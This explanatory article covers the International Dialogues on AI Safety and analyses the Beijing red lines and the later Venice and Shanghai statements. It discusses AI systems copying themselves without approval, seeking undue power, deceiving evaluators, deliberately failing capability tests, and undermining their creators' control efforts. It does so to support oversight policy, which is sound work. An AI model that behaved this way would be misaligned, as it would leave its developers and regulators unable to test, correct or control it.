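# How Western and Chinese scientists agree red lines for AI: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

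## What is a scientists' consensus statement on AI red lines, and who writes them?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. At the end of each meeting, the participants sign and publish a short joint statement. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers.

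Most of the signatories are professors, and the others include company executives, heads of institutes and former officials. None of them could make the limits binding, and their signatures do not commit their governments or employers.

### The vocabulary

A red line is a stated limit that an AI system, or its developer or user, must not cross whatever the benefit. Most safety rules instead weigh a risk against a gain. One example of a red line is the Beijing limit on self-improvement, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up as a problem for AI research. If a company could halve the cost of its next model by letting the current one rewrite its own training code with no one checking, a cost-benefit rule might allow it, but the red line would forbid it however large the saving. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, whose lead author signed the first three IDAIS statements,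 want red lines to constrain both advanced AI and the actors behind it.

A consensus statement is a short text that everyone who signs accepts as a whole, including every red line in it, usually without recorded dissent. A simple example from outside IDAIS is the 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, the sentence was kept short so that as many people as possible could accept it, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did sign. But keeping it short meant leaving out detail. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not said how to reduce the risk or who should do it.

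The Center for AI Safety wrote its sentence first and then collected signatures, as organizers of open letters usually do. In October 2026, for instance, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced cyber-capable AI, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. IDAIS statements instead come out of a meeting. In London, the participants drafted and signed theirs over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The groups are small, and the signatory lists for the first four meetings have between 19 and 32 names.

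In Track 2 dialogue, private experts from different countries talk to each other. They can inform their governments but cannot bind them. Track 1 is diplomacy between officials. The IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 was Track 2. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) records that the group presented its list of red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day. American and Chinese officials held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva that May, and only they could have committed a state to anything. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that neither firm had promised any concrete safety measure by signing.

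Capability is what a system can do if it tries or is asked, and propensity is what it tends to do. The Beijing wording, as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024), covers both. Its limit on capability is that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", so a system that could do this would cross the line even if it never had. The wording also limits conduct, since no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A system that could grab power but doesn't would stay within that limit.

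Limits on capability and limits on propensity call for different evidence. Researchers can check a capability by asking the system to perform the task in a laboratory, but to learn about a propensity they have to watch what the system does when nobody has asked. By July 2025, in Shanghai, the signatories were using both words. According to IDAIS, they wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts".

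### Why scientists took this up in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Washington and Beijing had no official channel for discussing AI red lines. Presidents Biden and Xi did not agree until that November that their officials should talk about AI safety, and the officials did not meet until the following May, Meaghan Tobin reported in the New York Times in September 2024. The British government's AI Safety Summit, also in November 2023, produced a declaration backed by 28 countries, but Tobin wrote that neither that summit nor its successor in Seoul set specific policy goals. The first IDAIS meeting took place a few weeks before the British summit, and one of its declared aims was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

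The fullest case for sending private scientists is in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings. Heide helped to set up the first IDAIS meeting, so the guide is good evidence of what the meeting's organisers had in mind, but it is not an independent assessment of whether the format works. Guest, Aird and Heide argue that the United States and China are among the leaders in building powerful AI, but get on so badly that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by itself. Officials who meet tend to negotiate, while scientists speaking for themselves can more easily treat the meeting as a joint inquiry, partly because technical questions more often have a right answer that both sides can work towards. The habit of working together may then carry over into talks about policy.

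The guide also warns that outsiders may accuse participants of dealing with an adversary, and that a government may see the talks as an unauthorised attempt to influence its foreign policy. Scientists may accept these risks out of a sense of duty. Tobin found that those who met in Venice felt some obligation to help contain the technology their own research had produced.

The scientists hoped a shared list would help with the problem of rivalry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who took no part in the dialogues, told Tobin that each country fears the other will "zoom ahead" if it slows down for safety. Suppose both countries would prefer that nobody build a system that copies itself, but each would rather build one than be the only country without one. Each side's restraint then depends on what it expects the other to do, and good intentions are of little use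 if the rival can't see them. Guest and colleagues thought that a public account of a dialogue might help by making it common knowledge that experts in both countries worry about the same dangers, so that each group knows the other does. That might keep both sides from skipping safety measures on the assumption that the other won't reciprocate.

A red line, such as a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval, gives rivals a common point at which to stop and some way to notice if the other side has passed it. If they only promise to be careful, each can still suspect that the other's standard is looser. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing who signed the Beijing statement, made a similar argument in interviews that month, which AI Safety in China summarised. He said countries clearly share an interest in not losing control of AI, so they might agree on global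 "bottom lines", as they have for civil aviation safety, while each handles everyday risks at home.

The weakness of a shared red line is that it reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that the other side has stopped there, and a list of limits does not by itself make that possible. Sheehan expected suspicion to be "baked in".

### The founders, the Safe AI Forum and the five meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting, two from the West and two from Tsinghua University. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, for his work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on making AI provably beneficial. Andrew Yao, also a Turing Award winner, is a dean at Tsinghua, where his course has produced the founders of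 many of China's leading technology companies. Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and later became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton, whose name often comes first in the headlines, is not one of the founders and first signed a statement in Beijing.

The organising work began inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI described how it ran the first meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private discussions between people who disagree. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that has run IDAIS since. The forum started as a "fiscally sponsored" project, with FAR.AI as its legal and financial home, and became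 independent in the second half of 2024. It describes its mission as driving global coordination to minimise extreme risks from AI, and it also does research on governance and advises other non-profits.

The forum finds a different local host for each meeting. Meetings have alternated between Europe and China, and none has yet taken place in the United States. Guest and colleagues had instead suggested fairly neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland.

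| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | A shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 (6–8 in one account) | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines |
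| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks that use AI |

The London dates come from Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Two of the earlier entries need a comment.

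IDAIS dates its first meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the press release. In the release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the organisers wrote that the event had taken place "earlier this month". One magazine account wrongly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably because its writer confused it with the British government's summit, which was held there in November.

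IDAIS and Tobin both date the Venice meeting to 5–8 September, while FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives 6–8 September. IDAIS also describes a three-day event, so the longer range may include a day for arrivals.

Other groups of scientists also write joint texts on AI safety. In May 2026 Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The organisers wanted to increase investment in safety research rather than decide what AI systems must never do.

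### The Cold War precedent

The Beijing signatories wrote that in the depths of the Cold War, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear ...". The obvious scientific precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later about thirty of them did so in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), credits them with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several later agreements. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, and the historians whom Guest and colleagues cite are more reserved. Kraft and Sachse found that the participants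 never managed to set aside their national loyalties, though the belief that scientists could do so helped preserve goodwill when relations between the blocs were at their worst. Rubinson described how Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. On this evidence it seems safer to credit Pugwash with keeping the two sides in contact than with producing the treaties.

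AI is easier to get hold of than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb took the resources of a state, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the danger. The London signatories judged in 2026 that dangerous capabilities once "concentrated in states" are "fast becoming accessible to non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals". They also warned that releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is irreversible. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would therefore leave out many of the people who could do harm, unless each government also bound the companies and users on its own territory.

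## What exactly did the Beijing statement rule out?

Each of the five Beijing red lines limits what AI systems may do. None mentions a company, a government or a user, although only people and organisations can be held responsible for breaking a rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses people and organisations in a separate roadmap for enforcement, which takes up about half of the text. The lines themselves total about 120 words, so their meaning depends heavily on single adverbs such as "unduly" and "consistently".

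### Autonomous replication or improvement

The signatories first ruled out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The "and" means that a system must depend on a person for some necessary part of the work as well as for permission. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to set up a second copy of itself on a new server, and the agent does the whole job alone. A human approved the copy but nobody assisted, so the agent has shown an ability that the statement rules out.

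The line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A system that could train a different and better successor by itself would cross the line even if it never copied itself. The line therefore extends to the automation of AI research, because a system that could do all the work of a company's researchers could build its successor without them.

Copying is easier to define than self-improvement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes self-replication as well suited to a clear technical definition because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The article counts self-improvement as part of replication, but the argument works much better for copying, since a second copy is either running or not.

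Improvement has no such natural cut-off. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good policy. One difficulty they raised was that "self-improvement" could include something as ordinary as a compiler optimisation, which makes a program run faster. The Beijing statement does not say that the improvement must be substantial. Read literally, it rules out a system that could speed up its own code by one per cent without human involvement, as well as one that could redesign itself from scratch.

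A narrower definition has a drawback too. One participant in the study thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. For example, a ban on systems editing their own training code would be fairly easy to check, but a system might improve just as much by writing better training data.

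### Power seeking

One of the statement's five red lines is that "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." It is the only one purely about conduct, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the word "unduly." Without that word, the line would forbid an agent from renting a second server to finish its work on time, but including it means someone has to decide which gains in power are proper.

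*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks whether this wording covers giving a persuasive answer to a question, or gathering more computing power for a harmless goal that a user has set. The article suggests replacing it with a rule that a system must not take an action that leaves it with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". It also suggests a list of special cases to clarify the definition.

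Replacing "unduly" with "substantially" would make the rule easier to measure, but it would then depend only on the size of the gain, not on whether the system was entitled to it. If a company authorised an agent to take over all its purchasing, the agent would gain a great deal of power by accepting, so it might break the new rule even though nobody objected. An agent that quietly kept a password it no longer needed would gain little and might pass, yet most people would find it more worrying.

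The word "its" also limits the line to systems that increase their own power, so it doesn't cover people who use an obedient system to increase theirs. For example, a government that used AI to track all its opponents would not have crossed the line.

### Assisting weapon development

The red line on weapons limits how much a system can help people. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". "Actors" could mean anyone from a lone individual to a state. "Substantially" leaves room for some help, which is hard to avoid in a system that can explain basic science such as nuclear fission.

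The amount of help depends on who receives it. Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, returned to this problem with eight co-authors in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They found a ban on advising about such weapons difficult to define, because the effectiveness of advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A list of laboratory steps might save a trained virologist time but be useless to a novice, while an explanation of the basics might help only the novice. The Beijing signatories did not specify whose ability counts.

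"Design" is also a narrow verb, since a weapon has to be built and delivered too. The signatories broadened the red line by adding that systems should not "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", treaties that also ban producing and stockpiling the weapons. Only states can be parties to them, so the sensible reading is that no system should substantially help anyone do what the treaties forbid. The signatories added nothing similar for nuclear weapons, so the literal wording doesn't cover help with obtaining enriched uranium, which is usually harder than designing a bomb.

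The reference to the biological and chemical weapons conventions fits awkwardly with the word "substantially", which makes the red line a matter of degree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks are categorically intolerable and should be prohibited, while other risks should be managed.

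### Cyberattacks

The signatories wrote that no system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent ...". The word "autonomously" excludes systems that only help. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write attack code and then runs it himself, the chatbot has not crossed this line, even if the losses are serious. If he asked for help with a nerve agent instead, the weapons line might apply, because it covers assistance.

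The word "serious" excludes petty attacks, but the signatories didn't say how large a loss must be to count. They also chose money as the measure, so anyone applying the line to an attack that shuts down a hospital for a day has to decide what financial loss would be "equivalent". A World Economic Forum article proposed a simpler rule a year later: AI systems must not break into computer systems without authorisation, because doing so violates property rights, threatens privacy and national security, and undermines human control. An AI system that broke in and took nothing would breach that rule, but it would cross the Beijing line only if it could also do serious damage.

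The Beijing line makes no exception for attacks that a network's owner has permitted. Companies pay security testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. An AI system that could do this work unaided could probably also attack a network without its owner's permission, and that ability alone would put it over the line. Some defensive work doesn't have this problem. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports that Russell belongs to a Californian team that uses AI to screen emails for phishing and watch for suspicious activity inside networks. Neither task requires a system that can break into any network.

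### Deception

The last red line prohibits deception only about the other red lines, which cover replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross "any of the preceding red lines". An AI system that lied about the weather, or told a user that it was human, would not breach this line.

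This line makes sense as a way to protect tests of the other four. Suppose evaluators initially think a system is as likely as not to be able to copy itself. Their test catches nine in ten of the systems that can, and never raises a false alarm. If capable systems don't try to hide the ability, a clean result cuts the chance that this one can copy itself from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.55). But if every capable system recognised the test and failed on purpose, all systems would get a clean result and the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

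The deception line covers a system's "likelihood or capability", so it applies to a system that hides what it is inclined to do as well as one that hides what it can do. Evaluators need to know both, because the power-seeking line is about conduct and most of the others are about ability.

Because of the word "consistently", a system that only occasionally succeeds at deception does not cross the line. That is reasonable where evaluators can repeat a test many times, since a system that fools them once in twenty attempts will be caught in the other nineteen. It is less reassuring where a single wrong verdict is enough to release a dangerous system. The signatories also named only designers and regulators, so as written, a system could mislead an independent laboratory without crossing the line, provided the developer and the regulator still understood it correctly.

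### Three kinds of rule in one list

The five lines limit different things: what a system can do, what it does, and how much it helps people. A developer would have to meet each kind in a different way.

| Line | What it limits | Qualifier | Does a system cross it if it could, but never does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Ability | "explicit human approval and assistance" | Yes |
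| Power seeking | Conduct | "unduly" | No |
| Weapon development | Help to people | "substantially" | Only if people can get the help out of it |
| Cyberattacks | Ability | "autonomously", "serious" | Yes |
| Deception | Ability | "consistently" | Yes |

A system that could copy itself breaks the replication line even if it refuses every request to do so. AI companies rely heavily on training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusing can keep a system within the weapons line, at least until someone finds a prompt that gets round the training, because a refusal doesn't make anyone more able to design a weapon. But it doesn't help with limits on ability, such as the replication line. To meet those, a developer would have to keep the system from acquiring the skill, or remove the skill afterwards.

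Restricting the system's access to the outside world might be another way to comply, but the text is unclear on this. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot copy itself to another machine, while the same model with an internet connection and a credit card perhaps can. Good security is therefore enough if "able" refers to the system as installed, but makes no difference if the word refers to the model by itself. The signatories did not specify which they meant.

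The weapons line also doesn't say what an increase in ability should be measured against. Suppose that anyone can already download a model that gives terrorists dangerous advice. A second model offering the same advice would add very little to what they can do, so it might stay within the line even though it is no safer than the first model, which crossed it. The signatories could have avoided this by specifying a baseline, such as what a person could do with a library and a search engine.

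People close to the dialogues have restated the lines as different kinds of rule. In the press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers wrote that the scientists wanted to prohibit developing systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. This version turns power seeking into an ability and makes the cyberattack line about helping people. It also drops the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". Almost any capable chatbot enables some cyberattack, so someone who read only the release would think the group had ruled out far more than it did.

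Russell, by contrast, told reporters in Hong Kong in January 2025 that the dialogues had produced "behavioral red lines", a list of things that "you definitely don't want the systems to do", according to Gu. In his version, systems should not replicate themselves "without permission". A system that could copy itself but did not do so without permission would meet this standard but violate the Beijing statement he signed.

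A strong enough proof of good behaviour narrows the gap between a limit on behaviour and a limit on ability. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum wanted developers to give "high-confidence guarantees of compliance", as in aviation and nuclear power. A developer who could prove that no input would ever make a system copy itself would have achieved most of the purpose of a limit on ability. But the proof would cover only the system as built. If someone stole the model and retrained it, the proof would no longer apply, and the model would still have the ability to copy itself.

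The same paper separates unacceptable behaviours from unacceptable uses, which are things that people must not do with AI. Governments usually deal with unacceptable uses by punishing offenders afterwards, but they can address behaviours beforehand by setting design requirements. None of the Beijing lines restricts uses, whereas most existing law does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that bans on uses were more numerous and more strictly enforceable than bans on capabilities, and that about half of the use bans were in binding law. A government in one of these jurisdictions would therefore have fewer existing rules to build on if it adopted the Beijing lines than if it banned particular uses.

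The signatories called their five lines a "non-exhaustive list" and promised to build on it at later meetings, so the absence of a practice, such as killing people, does not mean they approved it. The World Economic Forum authors' list of candidates includes bans on AI systems physically attacking humans, with a possible exception for regulated military use, impersonating a human, and carrying out unauthorised surveillance. None of these is among the Beijing five. Those five all cover behaviour that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe or hide one that is coming, which fits a statement that opens with "catastrophic or even existential risks".

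### The enforcement roadmap

The document's Chinese title, which AI Safety in China translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", does not mention red lines. It is arguably the better description, since much of the text is about registration, audits, proof and money.

The signatories first called on governments to "immediately" start registering models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Developers can estimate compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, before they start, so a compute threshold would let governments learn about large projects in advance. A capability threshold might catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, though only after someone had tested the model. The signatories gave no number for either threshold. They wanted registration to give governments a view of the most advanced AI within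 their borders and "levers" to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

Next, national regulators would adopt "globally aligned requirements" to keep systems from crossing the lines. To encourage this, the signatories proposed making access to global markets depend on passing an international audit. The auditors would examine a country's regulations, not individual companies or models. If a country let its companies release systems that could carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, its regulations would fail the audit, and other countries would close their markets to all its AI companies, including the careful ones. Those companies would then have a commercial reason to press their government for stricter rules.

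The signatories expected this to succeed in "effectively preventing development and deployment of systems that breach red lines". That seems too strong. Losing foreign customers hurts a company that sells abroad, but it would do little to a military laboratory or a firm with a large enough market at home, and someone who gives a model away has no sales to lose. The signatories also called for measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies, and for multilateral institutions and agreements with "enforcement mechanisms". These might reach the cases that market access misses, but the statement gives no details of how they would work. It does not mention fines, liability or an order to shut a system down, all of which appear in the later World Economic Forum account of enforcement.

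Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These are very different standards. A test shows that a system did not cross a line in the cases tested. A quantitative guarantee puts an upper limit on the chance that it will, and a proof shows that it cannot, if the proof's assumptions hold.

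The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. A company could sell a system that nobody understood if regulators had to prove it was dangerous, but not if the company had to prove it was safe. Russell used nearly the same wording in a statement on the website of the American senator Chuck Schumer, writing that "the onus should be on developers" to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators.

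The practical objection is that developers may have no way to meet this standard. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* considers whether they can prove that a system based on a large language model will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot." The inner workings of these models are too opaque, and people who set out to trick a model keep finding inputs that its developers never tried. The article answers that a regulator sets the safety level for a nuclear power station according to what the public needs, whether or not the operator yet knows how to reach it. That position is consistent, but if the Beijing burden of proof had been applied strictly in 2024, it might have kept every leading language model off the market, which is not obvious from the statement's mild wording.

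It also matters when the proof is due. Russell told the reporters in Hong Kong that governments could reasonably demand it "before you can put a system out there". The Beijing signatories wanted to keep "developed or deployed systems" within the lines, which covers systems that haven't been released. For limits on ability, requiring proof during development is safer, because a system that can copy itself could do so inside the company that trained it, months before any customer sees it.

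Finally, the signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed this, but the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that he publicly argued for at least 10 or 15 per cent in the same month. He also said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research money on safety, a comparison that would have supported a higher figure. The newsletter noted that Ya-Qin Zhang, another signatory, also backed a minimum below a third. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted much more spending on safety, but weaker evidence that they wanted the minimum to be a third.

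Most of the roadmap depends on tests that did not exist in March 2024. A government could begin registering large training runs at once, but a developer cannot show that a system stays within limits such as "unduly" or "substantially" until someone defines those words in a way that can be tested, and auditors cannot judge national rules against standards that nobody has written. The signatories knew this, and wrote that researchers should operationalise the lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". They did not set a date or say who would decide when the risk had become meaningful. The tests are also the best way to find out how close a system is to crossing a line, so without them that decision would have to rest on judgement.

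## What did the Oxford, Venice, Shanghai and London statements add?

Only the Beijing meeting produced a list of red lines. The Oxford signatories had called for such lines five months earlier. The Venice, Shanghai and London statements mostly cover what developers and governments should do as AI systems become more dangerous.

### Oxford, October 2023

The Oxford statement, which CHAI published, recommended "defining clear red lines" but proposed none. Under its recommendations, operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a line, along with every copy of it, and governments would cooperate to build and preserve the ability to do so. The Beijing statement lists five red lines but doesn't mention shutting systems down.

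Shutting down every copy would be hardest in the cases where it mattered most. A system that can copy itself without help may have copies that nobody knows about, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone may be running it on a private machine. The signatories had seen part of this problem and wanted compulsory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and modified versions. But a government can only register a downloaded copy if it finds out who has it.

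Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require developers of the most advanced models to accept outside audits of their models' safety and their own information security. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Asking for predictions is a good idea because a wrong one shows the regulator that a company doesn't understand its own product, even if nothing bad happens. For example, a company might predict that its model can't write working attack code, and an auditor might then get it to do so in an afternoon.

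Two of the Beijing demands started at Oxford. One was that at least a third of AI research spending go to safety. The other put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy regulators before release, and also during training for the most advanced models, that a system will not cross the lines. Stuart Russell said in the press release that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

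The Oxford signatories also raised concerns that did not become red lines in Beijing. They wrote that AI systems already produce convincing misinformation, and that even systems which do what their designers want "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The second concern would have been hard to turn into a red line, since the harm might come from the combined effect of thousands of obedient systems, none of which does anything that a rule for a single system would forbid.

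### Venice, September 2024

The Venice signatories worked on how to enforce the existing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. They added no new red lines. In the resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024), they wrote that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross "red lines such as those defined" in Beijing.

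Their main addition was the early-warning threshold, a topic that had a place on the first day's programme, as IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) records. A red line by itself gives a developer no instructions until a system is about to cross it, and with something like self-copying that may be too late. An early-warning threshold is a lower level of capability, at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Applied to the Beijing limit on self-copying, the procedure would go roughly like this:

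1. Scientists and regulators pick out the skills that a system would need in order to copy itself, such as renting a server, moving its own files there and starting them up.
2. They choose a level of skill that falls clearly short of the whole job. This is the threshold.
3. The developer tests each new model. If the model is below the threshold, limited testing is enough and work goes on as usual.
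4. If the model is above it, the developer has to write a safety case, and outside experts may have to approve this before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model. Automatic checks confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone runs it in conditions the case did not cover.

Deciding how far below the line to set the threshold is difficult. Suppose a laboratory scores models from 0 to 100 on the skills needed for self-copying, where 100 means that the model can do the whole job unaided. The laboratory tests a model every month during training, the model gains at most 10 points between tests, and a test can understate its skill by up to 15 points. A model that scores just under the threshold might then really be 15 points better, and might gain another 10 before the next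 test. To keep a model from crossing the line between tests, the laboratory can therefore set the threshold no higher than 75. If progress speeds up to 30 points a month, the threshold has to come down to 55.

The Venice text has no numbers like these and no method for choosing them. It also defines thresholds only by capability. That suits most of the Beijing lines, but the one on power seeking limits conduct. Regulators would have to use a substitute, such as how much power a system could gain if it tried. Many useful systems might then set off the warning without having tried to gain power.

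The signatories wrote that the threshold builds on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies", in which some AI companies had already promised stronger safeguards as their models reach certain levels of capability. The Venice group wanted states to require something similar of everyone and to recognise each other's versions. A company that relaxed its own policy would then have to answer to a regulator, rather than mainly to its customers and critics.

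The signatories asked for safety cases because they thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A safety case is usually a structured argument backed by evidence, but the Venice statement defines it more strictly, as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems, the case should also cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. This makes sense because a model that is safe only while employees read its logs every day would stop being safe if the company moved them to another project.

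Independent auditors would check the developer's claims before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. The signatories also suggested AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. An engineer told to leave an alarming test result out of a safety case could then cite a professional duty to refuse.

The text is firmer on testing than on approval. States "should mandate" regular testing, but they only "could require" that experts approve a safety case before a developer continues. The plan is therefore weakest on approval, the step that would stop a dangerous project and burden developers most.

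The other two proposals were for states. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents to each other, agree on tripwires (events that oblige them to act) and prepare contingency plans. Without such an agreement, if a model developed in one country copied itself to servers in another, officials in the second country might first hear about it from the news, then have to work out whom to call and whether they may switch off the servers. An international body would bring the authorities together and could make access to markets depend on meeting its standards. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime "to prevent the development" of models that could cause a global catastrophe, a proposal as close to a ban as anything in the Beijing text.

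The remaining proposal was for research on verification, or checking what a developer or another state claims about its AI systems. A government that says it has trained no model above an agreed size will not want to prove it by opening its data centres to a rival. The signatories therefore asked for methods that protect secrets, and mentioned independent audits, record-keeping software and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might log how much computing it has done without revealing its purpose. The Venice group wanted researchers from several countries to develop these methods and try to break them, since neither side would trust a device that only the other had examined.

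In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Noor Al-Sibai of the website Futurism complained that the Venice statement was strong on what to do but "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might come about. Al-Sibai still thought the recommendations were probably good. The criticism is fair if the Venice statement is read on its own, because the text names loss of control and malicious use but describes neither in any detail. The signatories could leave out the detail because they referred back to the Beijing statement, but anyone who hadn't read that statement would not learn which dangers the thresholds were meant to warn of.

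### Shanghai, July 2025

An early-warning threshold works only if the tests are roughly accurate. In the example above, the laboratory could allow for a test that understates a model's skill by 15 points. But if the model deliberately does badly, the laboratory doesn't know how large the error is, so no allowance is safe. The Shanghai meeting was about this problem. It produced a consensus statement on "Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems", which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) dates to 25 July 2025.

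The Shanghai statement is best known for claiming that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. According to IDAIS, the signatories supported this claim with several examples and case studies. Such examples are better evidence of capability than of propensity, because one well-documented case can show that a system is able to get round a safety measure. To judge propensity, researchers also need to know how often the system does this and whether the test pushed it to. The claim also doesn't settle whether any system had crossed the Beijing line on deception, which requires a system to mislead its designers or regulators consistently. A system could undermine a safety measure only once and without hiding it.

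Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) took the sentence as a sign of greater urgency, because earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so this is an insider's view. The description of earlier statements holds for loss of control, which the Oxford signatories had called a risk from "future AI systems", but less well for misuse, since they had already complained that people could easily bypass existing safety filters.

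The Shanghai group said developers should have to carry out safety evaluations, red-teaming (in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. It also called for research on systems that are "safe by design", with safety planned from the beginning rather than added to a finished model. This fits the theme of the meeting, because developers who can't fully trust tests of a finished system have to rely more on how it was built.

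The third request was for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. IDAIS describes them as lines for actions AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". This is a change from the Beijing text, where most of the lines limited what a system is able to do, though Russell had already described the lines as behavioural in January.

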